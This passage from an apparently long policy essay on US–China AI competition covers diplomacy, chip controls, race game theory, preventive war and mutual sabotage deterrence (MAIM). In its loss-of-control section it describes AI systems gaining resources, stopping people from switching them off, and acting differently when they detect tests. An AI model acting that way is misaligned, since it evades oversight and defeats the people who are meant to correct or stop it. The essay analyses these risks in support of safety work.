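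Bessent defended both policies, saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that requiring a human in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". The year's events support him to that extent, since China agreed to discuss AI risks without first demanding an end to chip controls.

But this was an easy test. China gave up very little by agreeing to a channel and a dialogue, so it had little reason to withhold them as leverage. It might well ask for chips in return for letting inspectors into its data centres. Negotiations can also weaken the export controls. Hawks could fairly blame the talks for the administration's delay in blacklisting DeepSeek and other Chinese companies. Disputes over Taiwan may threaten negotiations more than disputes over chips, since China suspended nuclear arms-control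 talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island.

### A trap, a foundation or a temporary bargain

Dodge and Hochberg regard international rules for AI as a trap, and see China's plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization as an attempt to write those rules. Amodei and Doshi, who also support confrontation, are less worried and would combine talks with strict controls. The agreements so far have not required the United States to give up any chips or restricted its freedom to build models. But Washington would fall into such a trap if it delayed controls to protect a dialogue that never produced anything.

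Supporters of engagement see the same modest results as something to build on. Kyle Chan suggested at the October discussion that the two governments begin with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and add more as they go. Matt Sheehan wants experts to compare ways of testing for loss of control, including in models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and to discuss how to build secure test environments. None of this requires either country to accept a limit on its AI. Chan hoped the November meeting would lead to regular talks and a way to discuss incidents that cross borders. Regular meetings would be a fair early sign that the two countries can build on these results, but they would not show that either government would accept a rule it disliked.

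Accommodationists would probably expect AI agreements to last as long as both countries' interests support them. That view fits what happened after Obama and Xi promised in 2015 that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. American security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, although the decline had begun before the promise. By 2018, US officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

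On this reasoning, whether the AI agreements hold depends mostly on disputes unrelated to AI. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan and, according to Xinhua, Trump said that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. Glaser would want a lasting settlement over Taiwan first, because a promise to warn each other about accidents is worth much less between governments that expect to fight. Sheehan and Chan would address accidents first, because one could happen long before the two countries settle anything about Taiwan.

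## Does trying to win make war or an AI disaster more likely?

An AI accident or a war may also come sooner because both countries are trying to win. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue that a country racing toward superintelligence runs three risks: a rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of the AI. Hawks reply that the safest course is to get far enough ahead to slow down when it matters.

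### Three risks of a race

At most one country can win an AI race, and it might not be the United States. That risk alone is a weak reason not to race, since a country that holds back is easier to overtake. But Rendall and colleagues think American racing could draw China into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of, which would make the risk of losing a strong reason not to race.

A race could lead to war in several ways. Governments might automate more of their forces to keep up, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. A nuclear power that was losing ground might let AI make launch decisions. Leaders would also struggle to judge who was stronger. They can count missiles and aircraft, but tests of AI are imprecise, and one country may have secretly broken into the other's systems before a confrontation began. Both governments could then go to war expecting to win. The dispute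 over Taiwan is already the one most likely to start a war, and a race would raise its stakes because so many advanced chips are made there.

People could lose control of AI because of how it is trained. Developers reward the behaviour they want, but they largely don't know why a system behaves that way, and a system with very different aims could earn the same rewards. Gaining resources and stopping people from switching it off would help a system achieve almost any aim. Frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them, which makes bad aims harder to find. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043 at 50 percent or more.

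Racing increases this danger because building powerful AI is faster without making it safe. Developers in a hurry have less time for safety research and more reason to keep their work secret. They will also disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. But rivalry with China is only one source of the pressure. American companies also race one another, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing to stop racing would not by itself stop them.

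Rendall and colleagues think that one country's safety research can help even without an agreement, because no government gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. AI safety research may be harder to share. A study of nuclear cooperation that Hatz reviews found that sharing complex safety technologies requires close technical work and a lot of trust, since each country risks revealing sensitive information.

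### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

Aschenbrenner argues that the danger of losing control of AI is itself a reason to get well ahead. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could use part of it for extra safety work at the most dangerous stage. He argues that Washington could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. One of the models Hatz describes lends his argument some support, because closely matched competitors are especially dangerous in it. But in the same model, investment in safety can backfire by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

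A pause longer than the American lead would let China pass. Chinese models have usually trailed American ones by four to eight months, so a year's pause would probably lose the lead unless export controls slowed China too. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied the race to build the atomic bomb, doubts that secrecy would help much. Ord expects key ideas to leak even under security like that at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, leaving very little time for safety work. He therefore rejects plans that delay safety work until powerful AI is almost ready.

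Even a long lead helps only if the leader is willing to slow down and let it shrink. An American company that is eight months ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor, so it can't pause for eight months on its own without risking being overtaken. The government could make all the companies pause, but Trump has cited the lead as a reason not to be cautious, whereas Aschenbrenner expected it to leave time for caution.

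Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos and Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down are some evidence for Aschenbrenner's view. Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would share human aims, though that was truer before Trump's June 2026 order on early government access to new models. But neither Anthropic's delay nor Trump's order ended the US lead. They show that a leader will accept a small delay for safety, which is much easier than letting a rival catch up.

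Aschenbrenner's plan also assumes that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that the United States could then persuade or force China to accept its safety rules. Aschenbrenner focuses on foreign dictators and leaves out the danger that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator at home.

### A game with a chance of disaster

A simple game shows how much the choice to race depends on the chance of disaster. The payoffs below are invented, with the US payoff listed first in each pair.

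| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **United States races** | 10, 0 | 3, 3 |

If either country races, there is also a chance *p* of a disaster that leaves both with −20 instead. Racing against a rival that holds back yields 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 10 − 30*p*. That beats the 6 from holding back only if *p* is below 2/15, about 13 percent. If the rival races, racing yields 3 − 23*p* and holding back yields −20*p*. The difference is 3(1 − *p*), so racing is better unless disaster is certain.

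When *p* is below 13 percent, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so each country will race. When *p* is higher, the game resembles Graylin's Stag Hunt, and a country that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. It should do so when it thinks the probability *q* that its rival will hold back is above 3(1 − *p*)/(27*p* − 1).

| Chance of disaster if anyone races | Payoff from racing against a rival that holds back | How likely the rival must be to hold back |
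|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5 | Certainty is not enough |
| 15% | 5.5 | 84% |
| 20% | 4 | 55% |
| 30% | 1 | 30% |
| 50% | −5 | 12% |

Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the contest over superintelligence as a trust dilemma of this kind. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions also make a race extremely dangerous. In this game, their conclusion holds only if both governments think *p* is high. If Washington thinks *p* is 5 percent and Beijing thinks it is 20 percent, Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing's best reply is to race too.

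Abraham, Kavner and Moon find the same division in the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), using variables instead of particular numbers. In their model, the first country to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that stays cautious while its rival speeds up has a chance *x*, less than one half, of being first. If either country speeds up, both lose *c* because of the added danger. Speeding up against a cautious rival is worthwhile only if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is larger than *c*. A smaller advantage from coming first or a greater shared danger can therefore turn the dilemma into a problem of trust.

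They also examine a version in which the countries choose again each round until one builds AGI. Cooperation is easier if AGI is probably far off and cautious development brings greater benefits in the meantime. But AGI could arrive in any round and end the game. This weakens Graylin's case for tit-for-tat, because a country that speeds up may win before its rival can retaliate.

Beliefs about *p* cause disagreements both between and within the approaches. Accelerators usually act as if *p* is low or racing can lower it, so they concentrate on winning. Amodei worries about *p* but would hold China back with chip controls rather than rely on trust. Graylin and other supporters of engagement also worry about *p* and would use talks to build trust between the two countries.

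Accommodation bears less on *p* than on what happens to the loser. In the first table, a country that holds back while its rival races gets zero, which might mean a poorer but independent future. If China expected American domination to be as bad as the disaster, that payoff would be −20 instead. With *p* at 20 percent, China would then have to be 90 percent sure of American restraint before holding back, rather than 55 percent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials who think this way would accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. Reassuring the likely loser could therefore improve safety as much as persuading it that AI is dangerous.

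The game leaves out several things that could change the answer. It assumes that disaster is equally likely whether one country races or both do. If a second racer increased *p* from 20 to 35 percent, a country would do better to hold back even against a racing rival, with a payoff of about −4 instead of −5. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the limits of their model. They add that the follower may benefit from the leader's work, and that a minor accident could turn the public against AI and slow the country that hurried. The game also treats each country as a single player and doesn't let either attack the other's project.

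### Attacking before a rival is too strong

A country starts a preventive war because it expects to be much weaker later, and it may want only to keep what it has. Suppose China expected a war today to leave it with 40 points, after counting the damage, and expected to have 5 if the United States gained superintelligence and used it to dominate. Washington could promise China 50, and both countries would prefer that to a war. But once the United States had superintelligence, China could not make it keep the promise, so China might choose to fight for the 40. Delaney argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that the domination that might follow superintelligence is the unacceptable part, so a believable promise of restraint would remove the reason to attack.

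In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge such a war to be unlikely. Rendall and colleagues cite the paper to support their own doubts. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over computer research that looks harmless. An attack also might not end the rival's AI programme. History is somewhat reassuring too. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, when China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, but decided against it.

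Burdette and Demelash also conclude that a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this finding. One plausible reason is that a country with AGI would know what it stood to lose and might have better weapons for the attack. The United States, however, did not attack the Soviet Union during its own four-year nuclear monopoly. Still, the finding is a problem for hawks who want a permanent lead, because the United States could be the country most tempted to attack, just as China was about to catch up.

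The risk would rise if leaders came to believe that superintelligence was near. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and think a government might take that risk again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast. They argue that many policymakers would currently dismiss this as science fiction. In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) asks whether it is better to explain powerful AI to policymakers or mostly avoid the subject, since belief in its power could make war more likely. But avoiding the subject would leave governments less time to prepare an agreement, and they may learn of the danger anyway when a rival makes sudden progress.

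Contributors to the Perry World House collection disagree about whether the race itself is more dangerous than the uncertain period before AGI. One of them, the political scientist Sarah Kreps, argues that speeding up development could stabilize relations. A shorter period of uncertainty would give governments less time to misjudge each other. But it would also leave less time to make AI safe, and certainty that one country was about to win could persuade the other to attack.

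### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang propose using the temptation to attack as a deterrent. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Each country would make clear that it would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain total dominance through AI, so neither would try.

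IAPS sets out the argument as a series of steps:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. China therefore sabotages the American project or threatens to do so.
3. The United States backs down to avoid a world war.

The United States could threaten a Chinese project in the same way. IAPS distinguishes the prediction that countries will behave this way from the recommendation that they develop superintelligence slowly together under the threat of sabotage. Someone can accept the prediction and still think the recommendation is reckless.

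Sabotage would start with mild measures and escalate if they failed. A government might secretly disrupt a training run or corrupt a model, then damage data centres or cut off chip supplies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a regime may arise by default, because governments have often sabotaged rivals' military projects. It would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it.

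The main activity to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage for now. Data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have weak security, and chips come from a few suppliers. In their view, MAIM doesn't need the assured retaliation that nuclear deterrence relies on, because the saboteur disables the project before it becomes a threat, and it may not matter whether the victim can prove who did it.

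RAND's Michael Mazarr doubts that the threat is believable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that without nuclear weapons neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Cyberattacks would be easier, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI projects may learn to resist them. Governments could then carry out their threats only with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. This is hard to do while protecting model weights from theft, because many defences against theft also stop sabotage.

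Another objection is that nobody would know when to act. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* notes that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether countries could see enough of each other's AI development. Mazarr fears that they would watch each other with near-paranoia and might start a war over a mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country has shut down the American power grid, even though the exact threshold is unclear.

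The comparison is only partly convincing. Everyone would notice if the power grid went down, but a laboratory can hand its research over to AI gradually and out of sight. Two governments could disagree about whether the same laboratory had crossed the line. The inspections and regular talks that Hendrycks and Khoja propose would help, but the two countries have no agreement that would let inspectors check how much research a laboratory has handed over.

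The threat of sabotage might also fail to deter a country, which loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it, and so may as well try. Suppose attempting a project uses resources worth 1 point, and the project brings 10 points if it survives. A government that counted only those points would go ahead unless the chance of sabotage was above 90 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats of sabotage are still useful if they slow the project, push developers toward safer methods and reveal a rival's intentions. These are real benefits, but they depend on the project developing slowly enough for the rival to respond. Critics warn that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that it would take months or years according to most projections.

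They also argue that many objections to MAIM apply to any race for superintelligence, because governments would spy on each other, misread each other and consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed it. This is their best reply. It makes a good case for discussing limits on sabotage, but a weaker one for threatening sabotage, because a public threat could lead a rival to hide its project and prepare its own attack.

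Mazarr proposes nearly the reverse. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and each would improve its intelligence gathering, keep its own AI strong and make its society and data centres harder to damage. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so neither country would gain complete dominance at any single moment. If he is wrong and progress is sudden, a country that broke its promise would be harder to stop with its data centres dispersed and hidden. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience, together with ways to counter an adversary's AI weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down.

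### Which parts fit which approach

Confronters could easily adopt the threat to disable a Chinese project. Some of the obstructors Hausenloy describes would already use cyberattacks to punish a country that crossed a threshold. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends keeping advanced chips from dangerous users and staying competitive in AI. But its deterrent is mutual, so the United States would have to leave its own best projects open to Chinese sabotage. Pottinger and Gallagher could hardly accept that, since it would let Beijing block the victory they want.

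The talks about red lines and the data centre inspections fit engagement, though Hendrycks and Khoja expect countries to accept inspections only under the threat of sabotage. Graylin's hotlines would be useful if a government's training run suddenly failed and it needed to find out whether a rival was responsible. But regular secret cyberattacks would damage the trust that he and Triolo hope to build.

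Accommodationists could support the aim of preventing either country from dominating the other, which is also the aim of White's concert. They would be more likely to object to threats of sabotage, which work by frightening an adversary, because Glaser argues that a frightened adversary is more dangerous. Mazarr's promise not to attack and Patell and Guest's measures of restraint fit accommodationist reasoning better. Both could fail if one country made a sudden leap in AI, and an accommodationist might then want some ability to sabotage that country's project as a last resort.
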